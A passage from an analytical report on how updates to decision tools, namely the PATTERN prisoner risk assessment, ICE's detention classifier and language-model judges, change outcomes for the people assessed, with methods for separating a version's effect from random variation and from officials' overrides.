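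An adverse flip is not necessarily a mistake. Version 1.2 had faulty weights, so some of the 2,337 men who moved up may have been in too low a category before. But a reoffending rate describes a group, so it can't show which of those men the old version had placed too low.

### Who was reassessed in 2021

The Department first published its review on 20 January 2021, promising that the Bureau would reassess the 14,170 people (13,410 men and 760 women) whose category differed between version 1.2 and provisional 1.3. It then revised the text to say that the Bureau would correct only the typing errors and reassess the 1,745 people whose category changed as a result, by 28 February 2021. The Department explained in a footnote that nobody had recommended provisional 1.3 to the Attorney General, who had not approved it.

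There is a reasonable case for the narrower promise. Of the 14,170 people, 7,118 would have moved to a higher category based on an unapproved formula. The Bureau would have had to score them again once the final version was ready, and some might have moved back.

The errors disadvantaged people whom the corrected data placed in lower risk categories. In the test, 2,893 men and women moved from the two higher categories to the two lower ones. The faulty weights kept people in their position in the higher categories until the Bureau adopted new weights. The National Institute of Justice wrote that the errors had not affected anyone's ability to earn time credits, because the pandemic had kept prisoners from taking part in programmes. The same review notes, however, that PATTERN scores were one of several factors the Bureau used to choose people for home confinement during the pandemic. A wrong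 category could therefore already have kept someone from being transferred home.

The Bureau corrected the score sheets, and the corrected tool became version 1.2-R. In April 2021 the Bureau rescored everyone in custody by software, and by June version 1.2-R was in full use. More than 20 percent of the hand-recorded categories had differed from the software's, so the switch from hand scoring to software may have changed more people's categories than the new weights later did. The switch was not a version change in the sense used so far, because the rules stayed the same, but a prisoner would have experienced it the same way.

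Version 1.2-R kept the old weights, and by early 2022 they were affecting releases. The U.S. Department of Justice published its final rule on time credits in January 2022, and it reports that by 5 April more than 6,100 people had moved to supervised release or prerelease custody under the rule. The Bureau was still scoring everyone with version 1.2-R at that time. The Department's report calls that version "not a viable option for continued use" because its weights came from coding errors.

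### New weights and new cut points

The researchers estimated the weights for the final version 1.3 from a rebuilt dataset. In December 2021 they proposed cut points that again copied version 1.2's distribution. The Attorney General adopted the weights in April 2022. He kept the proposed cut points for the violent tools but replaced those for the general tools.

| Version | Use | Weights | Score at which medium risk starts, men's general tool |
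|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | From January 2020 | Estimated from faulty data; typing errors in the score sheets | 31 |
| 1.2-R | In full use by June 2021 | Same estimates, typing errors corrected | 31 |
| 1.3 as proposed | Not used with these cut points | Estimated from corrected and rebuilt data | 33 |
| 1.3 as adopted | From May 2022 | Same as proposed | 40 |

The release therefore both corrected an error and changed policy. To separate the two effects, an investigator has to change one part at a time. The U.S. Department of Justice did this for the cut points, using records of people released in fiscal years 2016 and 2017. With the new weights, the general tool classified an estimated 44.0 percent of men as minimum or low risk under the proposed cut points and 55.2 percent under the adopted ones. Because the weights were the same in both estimates, the whole increase of 11.2 percentage points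 comes from the cut points. For women, the share rose from 78.3 to 83.2 percent.

The new weights hardly changed the size of each category when used with cut points that matched the old distribution, but they moved about one person in nine to a different category in the November 2020 test. Raising the medium threshold from 33 to 40, by contrast, could help men near that threshold but not harm them. The Attorney General also lowered the top score for minimum risk from 11 to 5, which moved some men from minimum to low but did not stop them from using their credits.

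The 55.2 percent estimate covers only the general tool. To be in the lower categories overall, a man also needs a minimum or low result on the violent tool, which 57.6 percent of men had, so the overall share must have been smaller than 55.2 percent.

The Department openly treated the new cut points as a policy choice. It wanted to let more people earn and use credits, and to reduce racial disparities without endangering the public. The estimated share of Black men in the two lower categories rose from 31.7 to 43.1 percent, and the share of white men rose from 55.7 to 65.2 percent. White men had been 1.76 times as likely as Black men to be in those categories, and under the new cut points they were 1.51 times as likely. (The Department's table gives 1.42 for the second ratio, which does not match its own percentages.) The gap in percentage points narrowed much less, from 24.0 to 22.1.

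Under the policy, "low risk" covers riskier people than before. Men in the two lower categories of the general tool had an average reoffending rate of 28.1 percent under the adopted cut points. The Department considered this consistent with public safety, partly because the violent tool still excluded anyone it placed at medium or high risk.

### People whose category rose

The more generous cut points did not keep everyone from moving to a higher risk level. On the men's general tool, the new weights can add at most 10 points to the score a man had under version 1.2-R, while the threshold for medium risk rose by 9. A man at low risk could therefore reach medium risk only if he had exactly 30 points before and every possible increase applied to him. On the violent tool, the new weights can add up to 12 points, but the threshold stayed at 25. Much of the increase comes from past violence,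 which now counts double.

The invented 28-year-old from the start of this section is one of the people this affects.

| Item | General tool, 1.2-R | General tool, 1.3 | Violent tool, 1.2-R | Violent tool, 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 28 | 28 | 28 | 16 | 16 |
| Serious violence 5 to 10 years ago | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| High school diploma | −4 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Total | 30 | 32 | 20 | 26 |
| Category | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

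He moves from low to medium risk overall, although he has done nothing since his last assessment and the cut points have become more generous. To move to a halfway house or home confinement on time credits, a prisoner must have been at minimum or low risk in the last two reassessments, unless a warden grants an exception. Supervised release depends only on the last reassessment. To earn the five extra days of credit, a prisoner must also not have risen in risk over two consecutive assessments, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). If the rescoring counted as a reassessment, he would lose access to early release at once and might have to wait through two more assessments to regain all of it.

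His record would also make him look as though he had become more dangerous. Few people move to a higher category when the version stays the same. When the researchers applied version 1.3 to people's first and last assessments in prison, 3 to 5 percent had a higher category at the end, depending on the tool, and 25 to 35 percent had a lower one. In the November 2020 test, the change of version alone moved 5.4 percent of men to a higher category. Unless the file states which version produced each score, an official reading it later can't tell whether a man's conduct got worse or the Bureau started to weigh his past differently.

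The U.S. Department of Justice planned to rescore everyone with version 1.3 around 7 May 2022 and to recalculate eligible prisoners' time credits using the new scores. Score sheets from NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers, give the same date for the new cut points. The Department's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2024) confirms that the new version took effect that month.

It is much less clear what happened to the people whose category rose. Neither annual report's account of PATTERN states how many there were or whether any of them could keep their old category. In January 2021, the National Institute of Justice wrote that the Bureau would make sure the coding errors harmed no prisoner. The Department's description of the 2022 rescoring does not repeat that assurance for people whom the new weights placed in a higher category.

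The November 2020 table can't fill the gap because it compares version 1.2 with a provisional formula, on a different population and with cut points that the Department never adopted. A similar table is needed for May 2022, with version 1.2-R in the rows and the adopted version 1.3 in the columns. The Bureau was scoring prisoners by software by then, so it could have produced this table by running both versions on the day of the switch. A third run, with the new weights and the proposed cut points, would have shown which part of the update changed each person's result. Prisoners would also need this information to ask for a correction, whether or not they could get a court to review the score.

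Version 1.3 was still in use in January 2026, according to the Bureau of Prisons' *PATTERN Risk Assessment* page. The Department has reasons to replace it. The National Institute of Justice found that among people released in fiscal year 2019, Black men were more than 6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same general score, and that this gap had grown since earlier reviews. In 2023, the Bureau began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a way to measure reconvictions, because an arrest does not prove that someone committed a crime. If the Department retrains PATTERN to predict reconviction, the tool will need new weights and probably new cut points, and people with unchanged records will change category again.

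## Separating a version change from random variation in language models

PATTERN always gives the same result for the same input, but a language model usually doesn't, because it generates words partly at random. Before attributing changed decisions to an update, an investigator has to measure how often each version gives different answers when run repeatedly on the same case.

### Why one version gives two answers

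At each step of its answer, a language model computes a probability for every possible next word. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a less probable word. Suppose the model has a 70 percent chance of writing "approve" and a 30 percent chance of writing "refuse" for one borderline disability claim. Two runs on that claim will disagree 42 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.3, doubled because either run can be the refusal). If the chance of "approve" is 99 percent, two runs will disagree about 2 percent of the time.

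At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable word. This removes much, but not all, of the variation, because suppliers' computers process many requests together and tiny rounding differences can change which word is picked when two are almost equally probable. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) sent identical consumer complaints to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on different days at temperature zero, and 97.2 percent of the decisions matched.

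To measure the noise, the investigator has to let the random seed vary. With a fixed seed, each version would repeat its own answer exactly, so the noise would appear to be zero even though the version could have given other answers.

The amount of random variation depends on the model, so an agency can't use a figure from someone else's test. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) had six models apply rules to customer-support dialogues three times each. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between runs and 0 is no better than chance, the models scored between 0.74 and 0.97.

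*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested models on contract questions, changing the instructions instead of the model version and repeating every run three times. With one small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, nine answers to six questions changed between two sets of instructions. But the model also gave inconsistent answers to all six questions when the instructions stayed the same. With only one run per question, the changes would have looked like an effect of the new instructions.

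Small differences in how the software presents a case can also change the answer. Priest tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each possible decision instead of text. Reversing the order of the three options moved its probabilities almost three times as much as running the same text again. A comparison of versions therefore has to use the same text, instructions and option order.

### Measuring the noise floor

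The paired re-run used for PATTERN needs extra runs to work with a language model.

1. Take a sample of past files, using the exact text that the model received.
2. Run every file twice under the old version and twice under the new one, with the same instructions and settings. Mix the runs together on the same day, so that a fault on the supplier's side is less likely to affect only one version.
3. For each version, count the files whose result differs between its two runs.
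4. Average the two same-version flip rates. This is the noise floor.
5. Compare a run of the old version with a run of the new one and count the flips. Averaging over all four possible pairings gives a steadier figure.
6. Subtract the noise floor from the cross-version flip rate. The excess is the part that the version change adds.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 benefit claims.

| Comparison | Claims that flipped | Rate |
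|---|---|---|
| Old version, run twice | 40 | 4% |
| New version, run twice | 30 | 3% |
| Noise floor (average of the two rates) | | 3.5% |
| Old version against new version | 120 | 12% |
| Excess | | 8.5 points |

An investigator who ran each claim once under each version would report that the update changed 12 percent of results, although 3.5 percentage points of that would have appeared without any update.

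The excess is an estimate, so it needs a confidence interval. If *a* and *b* are the same-version flip rates, *c* is the cross-version rate and *n* is the number of files, the standard error is approximately

√{[*c*(1 − *c*) + (*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*))/4] / *n*}.

In the example this is 1.1 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent interval of 6.3 to 10.7 points. With 200 files and the same rates, the interval would run from under 4 to over 13 points. The formula treats the three rates as independent, but the same borderline files tend to flip in every comparison, so the true uncertainty is probably a little smaller.

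### What the excess measures

For a single file, let *p* be the chance that the old version approves it and *q* the chance that the new version does. Two runs of the old version disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), two runs of the new version with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), and one run of each with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average same-version rate from the cross-version rate leaves (*p* − *q*)², which is zero only when both versions are equally likely to approve the file.

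The excess is therefore the average squared change in the chance of approval. Apart from sampling error, it is zero only if no file's chance changed. It doesn't measure how many people were affected. An excess of 8.5 points across 1,000 claims could mean that 85 claims went from certain approval to certain refusal, or that 340 claims went from a 75 percent chance to a 25 percent chance.

Squaring also keeps the excess small when a change is slight but widespread. If every applicant's chance of approval fell from 50 to 40 percent, the agency would approve 100 fewer claims in every 1,000, but the excess would be only 1 percentage point. An agency should therefore report the change in the approval rate alongside the excess, and test whether more decisions flip in one direction than the other, as McNemar's test does.

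Measuring the effect of a version change on borderline claims takes a larger sample than measuring it across all claims. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 claims lie close to the approval threshold. Among these, 30 percent flip when the old version runs twice, 20 percent when the new version does and 45 percent between versions. The excess over the average same-version rate is 20 points, but its interval runs from about 9 to 31. Narrowing that to 5 points either way would take about 520 borderline claims, or 5,200 claims picked at random. Evaluators can test fewer claims by selecting borderline ones deliberately, then weighting them by their actual share of all claims when estimating the overall rate.

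Two runs per version are enough to estimate an average, but not to show how the update affected one person. A claimant who wants to know whether the update caused her to lose the benefit needs many runs of her own file on both versions. If the old version approves it in 18 of 20 runs and the new one in 5 of 20, the update greatly reduced her chances, even though neither version always gives the same answer.

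### Two versions reviewing the same papers

A recent experiment on scientific peer review found differences between versions far larger than random variation. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, before the conference decided which to accept. Each model read a paper's main text, filled in the official review form and gave a rating from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). Guo counted a 3 or 4 as acceptance.

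Guo's preregistered main test compared an earlier and a later version of Anthropic's Claude Opus, and of Google's Gemini, on randomly drawn papers. Guo ran the models a second time only on a separate, smaller sample. The table shows results from both samples, with the noise floor and excess calculated from the smaller one.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
|---|---|---|
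| Random papers compared | 183 | 60 |
| Accepted by the earlier version | 62% | 68% |
| Accepted by the later version | 10% | 15% |
| Papers that moved from accept to reject | 95 | 32 |
| Papers that moved from reject to accept | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller sample: flips between versions | 15 of 22 | 17 of 24 |
| Smaller sample: flips when the earlier version ran again | 1 of 22 | 5 of 24 |
| Smaller sample: flips when the later version ran again | 1 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
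| Noise floor | 4.4% | 16.7% |
| Excess | 63.8 points | 54.2 points |

Acceptance fell by 52 points for Opus and 53 for Gemini. When Guo ran the same version again, between one and five papers switched between accept and reject, except with two GPT models, where none did. The Gemini papers that switched on a re-run went in both directions, as expected from random variation, whereas every paper that switched between versions went from accept to reject. The smaller sample gives only a rough estimate of the excess. For Gemini, the formula above gives a range of about 33 to 75 points, but even 33 points is a large effect.

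Newer versions weren't always harsher. Acceptance rose from 46 percent with Opus 4.7 to 54 percent with Opus 4.8. Guo found that across eleven steps from one generation to the next, acceptance fell by 25 to 71 percentage points in six and changed by no more than 12 points in either direction in the other five.

Guo also tested which stage of the review produced the difference. A reviewer first writes a critique and then turns it into a rating. Guo removed all scores and recommendations from the critiques, then had each version rate both versions' critiques without seeing the paper. Replacing the earlier version's critique with the later one's lowered acceptance by 35 points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. For Opus, 24 points of the drop remained when a different model rewrote the critiques in neutral language and a third model rated them.

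The rewritten critiques from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. The extra weaknesses did not seem to be invented, because another model checked the lists against the papers and found support for 83 percent of the points from Opus 5.5 and 87 percent of those from Opus 4.6. Even if an agency uses a language model only to summarise files and not to recommend results, an update could double the number of problems listed in each summary without making the summaries noticeably less accurate.

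Still, peer review differs from public adjudication. Conference reviewers apply broad standards such as novelty and soundness, and the conference accepts only a limited share of papers. A benefit rule with specific criteria may leave less room for a model's decisions to drift, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

### Research proposals, essays and complaints

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) measured the noise floor for three pairs of open-weight models, which anyone can download, so no supplier could silently replace one during the test. The models scored up to 300 proposals for machine-learning research, and the top 30 percent formed the selected group. The flip rate is the share of that group that changes between two runs.

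| Model pair | Flip rate, old version run twice | Flip rate, new version run twice | Excess between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 | 24% | 29% | 11.9 points |
| Gemma 3 and 4 | 24% | 11% | 34.8 points |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2 | 38% | 2.7% | 13.8 points |

The noise floors are high. For the Qwen pair, about 70 percent of the raw difference between versions would have appeared without an update, so comparing a single run of each version would have exaggerated the effect more than threefold. All three excesses are positive, but their sizes are less certain. The paper's main table gives raw cross-version rates of 37, 39 and 59 percent, and subtracting the noise floors from those rates does not produce the published excesses above. The Mistral pair changed most according to the subtraction, but the Gemma pair changed most according to the published excesses.

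The newer Mistral model's 2.7 percent also shows that a low noise floor isn't always a good sign. The model gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, so almost nothing could change from one run to the next. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and a reader would have had no reason to suspect from them that the scores had become useless.

The newer models also didn't all change in the same direction. The newer Qwen model was more lenient than its predecessor, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. Without testing an upgrade, an agency therefore can't assume that it will make decisions stricter or more lenient.

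Student essays give similar results. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian practice exam essays three times each, and 11 of those models grade another 1,400 essays in English. In all five pairs of earlier and later models, strictness changed by more than chance would explain. The largest change was 133 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Repeated runs made a model's average grade more stable but no more accurate, because averaging reduces random variation but not consistent harshness.

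In Sunkavalli's tests, re-grading the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes, while the smallest change required about 100 essays. Samples of this size can detect a change in average strictness, but estimating how many individual results flipped takes many more files, as the invented benefit claims show.

Priest's study of complaints about US banks and other financial companies is closer to administrative decision-making, but it did not compare two versions. The models chose among no action, a non-monetary remedy and compensation. Priest sent 100 complaints, each rewritten in 36 styles, to the same models again on a later day. For GPT-4o-mini, the average outcome had not changed, and the interval around that result was narrow. Jev's probabilities differed from its earlier ones by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.021 when it scored identical texts twice, so random variation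 explained the whole difference. The 100 complaints were too few to confirm another of Priest's findings, that rewriting complaints in a standard style narrows the gaps between groups.

The check shows that two models behaved the same way over a short period while their names stayed the same. It did not test what would have happened if the company had switched to a new version.

### Experiments with legal questions

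Legal decision-makers already use language models. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a federal appellate judge who asked one whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and mentions an arbitration platform that the American Arbitration Association has developed. But the experiments on legal questions mostly compare models with people, or one supplier's model with another's.

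In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. They varied how sympathetically the file portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had shown the same pattern in this experiment, and professional judges the opposite. Posner and Saran tested only one model, but running the same appeal several times through each successive version would show whether an update changed the weight given to precedent.

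Carissa Chen's work comes closer to a test of changes over time. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* reports that she put 100 questions about the historical meaning of legal words, such as whether a tomato is a vegetable, to 16 commercial models in more than 800,000 queries. She concluded that the answers were inconsistent over time and that the same model might answer a question differently a few months later. She also considers the models inherently random, so any change between versions has to be compared with the random variation within one version. She did not ask the models to decide a full case file.

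Switching suppliers may affect decisions even more than updating a model. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* tested five systems on whether a party should break a contract when it has a better opportunity and the other side can be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breach every time, Gemini Pro 71.3 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9 percent of the time. In Zhang and Yang's study of research proposals, replacing a model with one from another family changed the selected group by 20 to 64 points more than noise alone, compared with 12 to 35 points for an update within a family.

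None of these experiments ran two versions on an agency's own past decisions, although the procedure above would allow it.

### A change in strictness or a change in order

Once an investigator has established that the excess is real, it matters whether the new version is stricter or ranks the cases differently. Suppose an agency approves claims that score 60 or more. The table shows how five claims might score under the old version and two possible replacements.

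| Claim | Old version | Stricter replacement | Reordering replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 64 | 70 |
| B | 66 | 58 | 54 |
| C | 61 | 53 | 63 |
| D | 57 | 49 | 62 |
| E | 50 | 42 | 48 |

The old version approves A, B and C. The new version scores every claim 8 points lower and approves only A, but lowering the threshold to 52 restores all the old decisions. Adjusting the threshold would also work if the new version stretched or compressed the scale, as long as the claims stayed in the same order.

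The reordering replacement also approves three claims, but they are A, C and D. No threshold can restore the old results, because any threshold low enough to approve B would also approve D. The new weights in PATTERN's provisional version 1.3 also reordered prisoners.

To tell a change in strictness from a change in how files are ranked, an investigator can set the new version's threshold so that both versions approve the same share of files, then count the decisions that still differ. If these are more frequent than the noise floor at those thresholds, the new version also ranks the files differently. Otherwise, it differs only in strictness.

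Guo's results show a mixture of both. When Guo selected the top 30 percent of papers by each version's own ranking, the two Opus versions agreed on about 46 or 47 of 56 papers, up from 32 when Guo used their ratings. For Gemini, agreement rose from 27 to 50 of 60. Separate thresholds removed well over half of the disagreement, but the versions still differed on about 17 percent of the papers. Some of that remaining disagreement is noise, but Guo's re-runs covered different papers, so they can't show how much.

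Telling a model what share of papers to accept did not substitute for setting a new threshold. When Guo told the models that the conference accepts about 30 percent of papers, Opus 4.6 accepted 92 percent and Opus 5.5 accepted 12 percent.

Moving a threshold also requires scores that are spread out enough. Guo's twenty models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, so the threshold between those scores could hardly be adjusted. Guo could set separate thresholds only by also asking each model to rate the paper from 0 to 100. An agency whose tool gives only "approve" or "refuse" has no threshold to adjust.

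The Gemma pair is a clearer case of reordering. Compared with Gemma 3, Gemma 4 was much stricter on proposals that human reviewers had rated in the bottom third, and more lenient on those in the middle and top thirds. Averaged over all proposals, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and Yang also tried converting old scores into new ones with a single straight-line formula, but for both Qwen and Gemma, the best such formula explained less than 8 percent of the variation in how much individual scores changed. Much of that variation was noise for Qwen, since a second run hardly reproduced it, but for Gemma it was mostly real.

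Correcting for strictness can still be worthwhile. In Sunkavalli's study, an update alone would have made a group of students' scores appear to drop by 133 points. Adjusting the grades to match a set of essays that people had already marked removed almost all of the apparent drop, and 30 to 100 such essays were enough to get most of the possible improvement. But the models still disagreed about individual essays, and the adjustment would not have restored the rank of a student whose essay had moved down relative to the others.

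Matching the old version's approval rate does not make the new version's decisions right. Guo's separate thresholds made the two versions agree more often with each other but did not detectably improve their agreement with human reviewers. If the old version approved too few cases, a threshold that reproduces its approval rate will also approve too few.

Zhang and Yang suggest that an agency test a new version on a fixed set of cases, in about 200 runs, before using it for decisions. If most scores fall on one value, as with the newer Mistral model, the agency should not use the version. If the order of the cases has changed by more than random variation, the agency should rescore the cases with the new version or keep the old one. If only the strictness has changed, it can adjust the threshold. Zhang and Yang set the exact limits after seeing some of their data, and have since tested them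 on only two more pairs of models.

A small test set can also understate the problem. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave scores on opposite sides of the acceptance line for 12.5 percent of 48 selected proposals. When Zhang and Yang repeated the comparison on 220 other proposals, the figure was 32.7 percent, and adjusting the scores for strictness reduced it only to 19.1 percent.

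## Checking whether the change reached the official's decision

When people object to an update, agencies often answer that the tool's output is only advisory. After US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) stopped its detention software from recommending release, a spokesman said that its officers always made the final decision, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*.

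An investigator can test that answer by comparing final decisions shortly before and after the update and counting how often officials override each kind of recommendation. If officials gave the tool's output no weight, they would release as many people after the update as before, overriding more detention recommendations to do so.

### Versions of the detention tool

ICE uses its Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whether to detain people while it seeks to deport them. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, reconstructed the tool's rules from documents they obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The software scores a person's risk to public safety, mostly from criminal records, and their risk of absconding, originally from facts such as family ties and a stable address. It rates each risk as low, medium or high and looks up the combination in a grid. ICE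 used this grid when it introduced the tool nationwide in January 2013.

| | Low public safety risk | Medium public safety risk | High public safety risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low flight risk | Release | Supervisor to determine | Detain, eligible for bond |
| Medium flight risk | Supervisor to determine | Supervisor to determine | Detain, eligible for bond |
| High flight risk | Detain, eligible for bond | Detain, eligible for bond | Detain, eligible for bond |

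A bond is money that a person pays to leave detention while their case continues. The tool could also recommend detention without bond. At first it did so only for people whose charges made detention mandatory and people who had returned after an earlier removal order. An officer records whether they agree with the recommendation, and a supervisor then decides. The supervisor has to write an explanation only when rejecting the recommendation, and can accept it without looking at the facts behind the score.

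ICE used 19 versions between 2012 and 2016. In January 2014 it lowered the highest score that counted as low public safety risk from 4 to 3, so people with 4 points could no longer get a release recommendation. In February 2015 it replaced nearly all the flight-risk factors with the person's date of entry. After that, only people rated low on both risks could get a release recommendation, according to *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020).

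The tool also stopped recommending bond that month. In *Declaration of David Hausman*, a statement for the Velesaca lawsuit over detention in New York, Hausman (2020) analysed 20,433 decisions by ICE's New York City office. He found that the tool last recommended bond on 13 February 2015 and did not recommend it in any of the 11,185 later cases, which run to September 2019. But ICE's spokesman said in 2018 that the tool could still make recommendations on bond.

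No such dispute exists over the release recommendation. ABA Journal reports that the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, confirmed it had removed that recommendation to match an executive order by President Trump. From 5 June 2017, when the change took effect, the tool could recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor.

### Decisions in New York

Officials could still set bond after the tool stopped recommending it. In New York, they set bond in 559 of 3,920 cases in 2014 and in 1 of 1,524 cases in 2016. This drop strongly suggests that the options the tool could recommend mattered. But the government had announced new enforcement priorities in November 2014, and outright releases also fell steeply, from 1,025 in 2014 to 84 in 2016. The figures can't separate the effect of the software from that of the new priorities.

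The removal of the release recommendation raises the same difficulty. Hausman's declaration reports that, among people the tool rated low on both risks, New York officials released 40 percent up to 5 June 2017 and 3 percent afterwards. The earlier period covers more than four years, several versions of the tool and two presidents. The table divides that period into shorter ones. The 2017 figures are split at the date of the update by subtraction from his totals.

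| Period | People rated low on both risks | Tool recommended release | Officials released | Release recommendations rejected, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 179 (54%) | 24% |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 29 (23%) | 63% |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 47 (42%) | 43% |
| 1 January to 5 June 2017 | 155 | 148 | 31 (20%) | 79% |
| 6 June to 31 December 2017 | 89 | 0 | 2 (2%) | |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 5 (3%) | |

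The last column gives minimums because the published totals don't link each recommendation to its decision. In early 2017 the tool recommended release for 148 people and officials released 31, so they must have rejected at least 117 of those recommendations.

By the first months of 2017, the release rate was already half that of 2016, although the tool was recommending release for almost everyone in the group. The fall from 20 to 2 percent is therefore a better starting point for measuring the June update's effect than the fall from 40 to 3 percent. However, ICE was also changing whom it arrested during the months being compared.

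After the update, the tool did not recommend detention for most of these people. In 2018 it referred 144 of the 163 to a supervisor instead. Officials could have released those 144 without overriding a recommendation, yet they released only five people in the whole group.

### The jump on 5 June 2017

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, narrows the comparison to the date of the update. He uses regression discontinuity in time, which estimates the trends in releases before and after the update and measures the gap between them on that date. If officials had been growing steadily harsher, both trends would slope downwards with no sudden gap.

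He found that the share of people released, outright or on bond, fell from around 10 percent of all decisions to around 5 percent. For every 100 people the tool assessed, about five fewer were released, which is about half of those who would otherwise have been released.

The method attributes this fall to the events of 5 June, assuming the kinds of people ICE was arresting did not also change abruptly that day. It cannot show how much each part of the update contributed. Besides removing the release recommendation, ICE cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, and the tool began recommending detention in more than 90% of cases. Hausman also says he could not separate the effect of changes to the flight-risk scores from the effect of changes to the recommendations.

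Removing the release recommendation may not explain the whole fall in the release rate. Officials had been rejecting well over half of release recommendations, so removing them could lower the rate by five percentage points only if the tool had recommended release in more than a tenth of all cases. In New York, it had done so in about 5 percent of cases since 2013. The cut in referrals may explain part of the remaining fall, because it turned many cases with no recommendation into cases with a recommendation to detain.

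The method also cannot separate the effect of a software change from the effect of a management instruction that begins on the same day. If supervisors had told officers that morning to stop releasing people, releases would have dropped in the same way. To rule this out, an investigator would need the emails and training notes that accompanied the update, as well as the decision data.

### Override rates for each recommendation

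Hausman found that before the June update, ICE officers overrode release recommendations well over half the time and detention recommendations almost never. In one study he cites, judges in criminal cases overrode 12 percent of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations. He suggests that ICE officers may defer more to detention recommendations because they answer to supervisors and lack a judge's independence.

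After the update, the tool recommended detention for people it would previously have recommended for release or referred, but officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often. When officers ordered a release against the recommendation, supervisors were more likely than before to overrule them. Officials therefore did not make up for the missing release recommendations.

A single override rate for all recommendations would have concealed this. Suppose a tool recommends release in 200 cases and detention in 800, and officials override 60 percent of the release recommendations and 1 percent of the detention ones. After an update, the tool recommends detention in all 1,000 cases and officials override 2 percent.

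| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Release recommendations overridden | 120 of 200 | None given |
| Detention recommendations overridden | 8 of 800 | 20 of 1,000 |
| Overall override rate | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| People released | 88 | 20 |

Although 68 fewer people went free, the agency could truthfully report that officials now agreed with the tool far more often and had become more willing to reject its advice to detain.

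ICE had a reason to want fewer overrides because, according to Koulish and Evans, it judged the tool partly by how often officials departed from it. Documents that Evans and Koulish obtained show that ICE changed scores and risk thresholds to reduce overrides. A low override rate can therefore mean that officials follow the tool's recommendations, or that the agency has changed the tool to match officials' decisions.

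### Officials who changed before the software did

Koulish and Evans argue that this happened in 2017. In their New York data, supervisors overrode about 15 percent of recommendations for people with a low public safety risk in February 2017 and almost 40 percent in May. The rate dropped quickly in June, when the new version stopped recommending release. On their account, officials began detaining low-risk people after the new administration told them to treat all immigration violations alike, and the software change then formalized that practice.

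The software change in June can't have caused overrides in February. The New York table also shows overrides before the change, with officials rejecting at least 79 percent of release recommendations in early 2017. But a rise in overrides doesn't prove that each official had become harsher. ICE was arresting more low-risk people, whose share of those detained without bond in New York rose from 14.3 percent in 2016 to 28.6 percent in 2017. More arrests of people with low ratings on both risks would produce more release recommendations, which officials were already much more likely to reject. The override rate for the whole low-risk group could then rise even if officials treated each kind of case as before.

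The timing also can't establish that the overrides led ICE to change the tool. The department gave the executive order as its reason, and the same change of policy could have led to both the overrides and the change to the tool.

The two accounts are compatible. Officials in New York had begun rejecting more release recommendations by the spring, and Hausman's estimate covers the further drop when the update arrived. The software therefore does not account for the whole rise in detention in 2017, but the spring figures do not rule out that it contributed.

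Override rates also move when neither the version nor the administration has changed. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) studied 1.4 million ICE cases from 2012 to 2016. Officers disagreed with low-risk ratings more often than with high-risk ones. Their overall rate of disagreement fell from 30 percent to a little over 15 percent in the year after the 2012 election, and rose from about 4 percent to almost 14 percent as the 2016 election approached. Each change occurred under a single version. Disagreement also varied by day of the week, peaking on Thursdays.

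An investigator therefore needs to know how much officials' decisions vary when the tool stays the same. One way to measure this is to repeat the before-and-after comparison at many dates when the agency did not change the tool. If the release rate often jumps by five points on such dates, a five-point jump on the day of an update is weak evidence that the update affected decisions. If it almost never does, chance and ordinary drift are poor explanations for the jump.

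### An experiment with admissions officers

The detention studies had to work with a change that ICE made for everyone at once, but Lee, Alvero and colleagues were able to randomise in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). They worked with a selective US university that gave its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, based on the predicted chance of admission. They built two models in the same way but trained one on a single year of past applications and the other on two, so the models differed much as a tool differs from its retrained successor.

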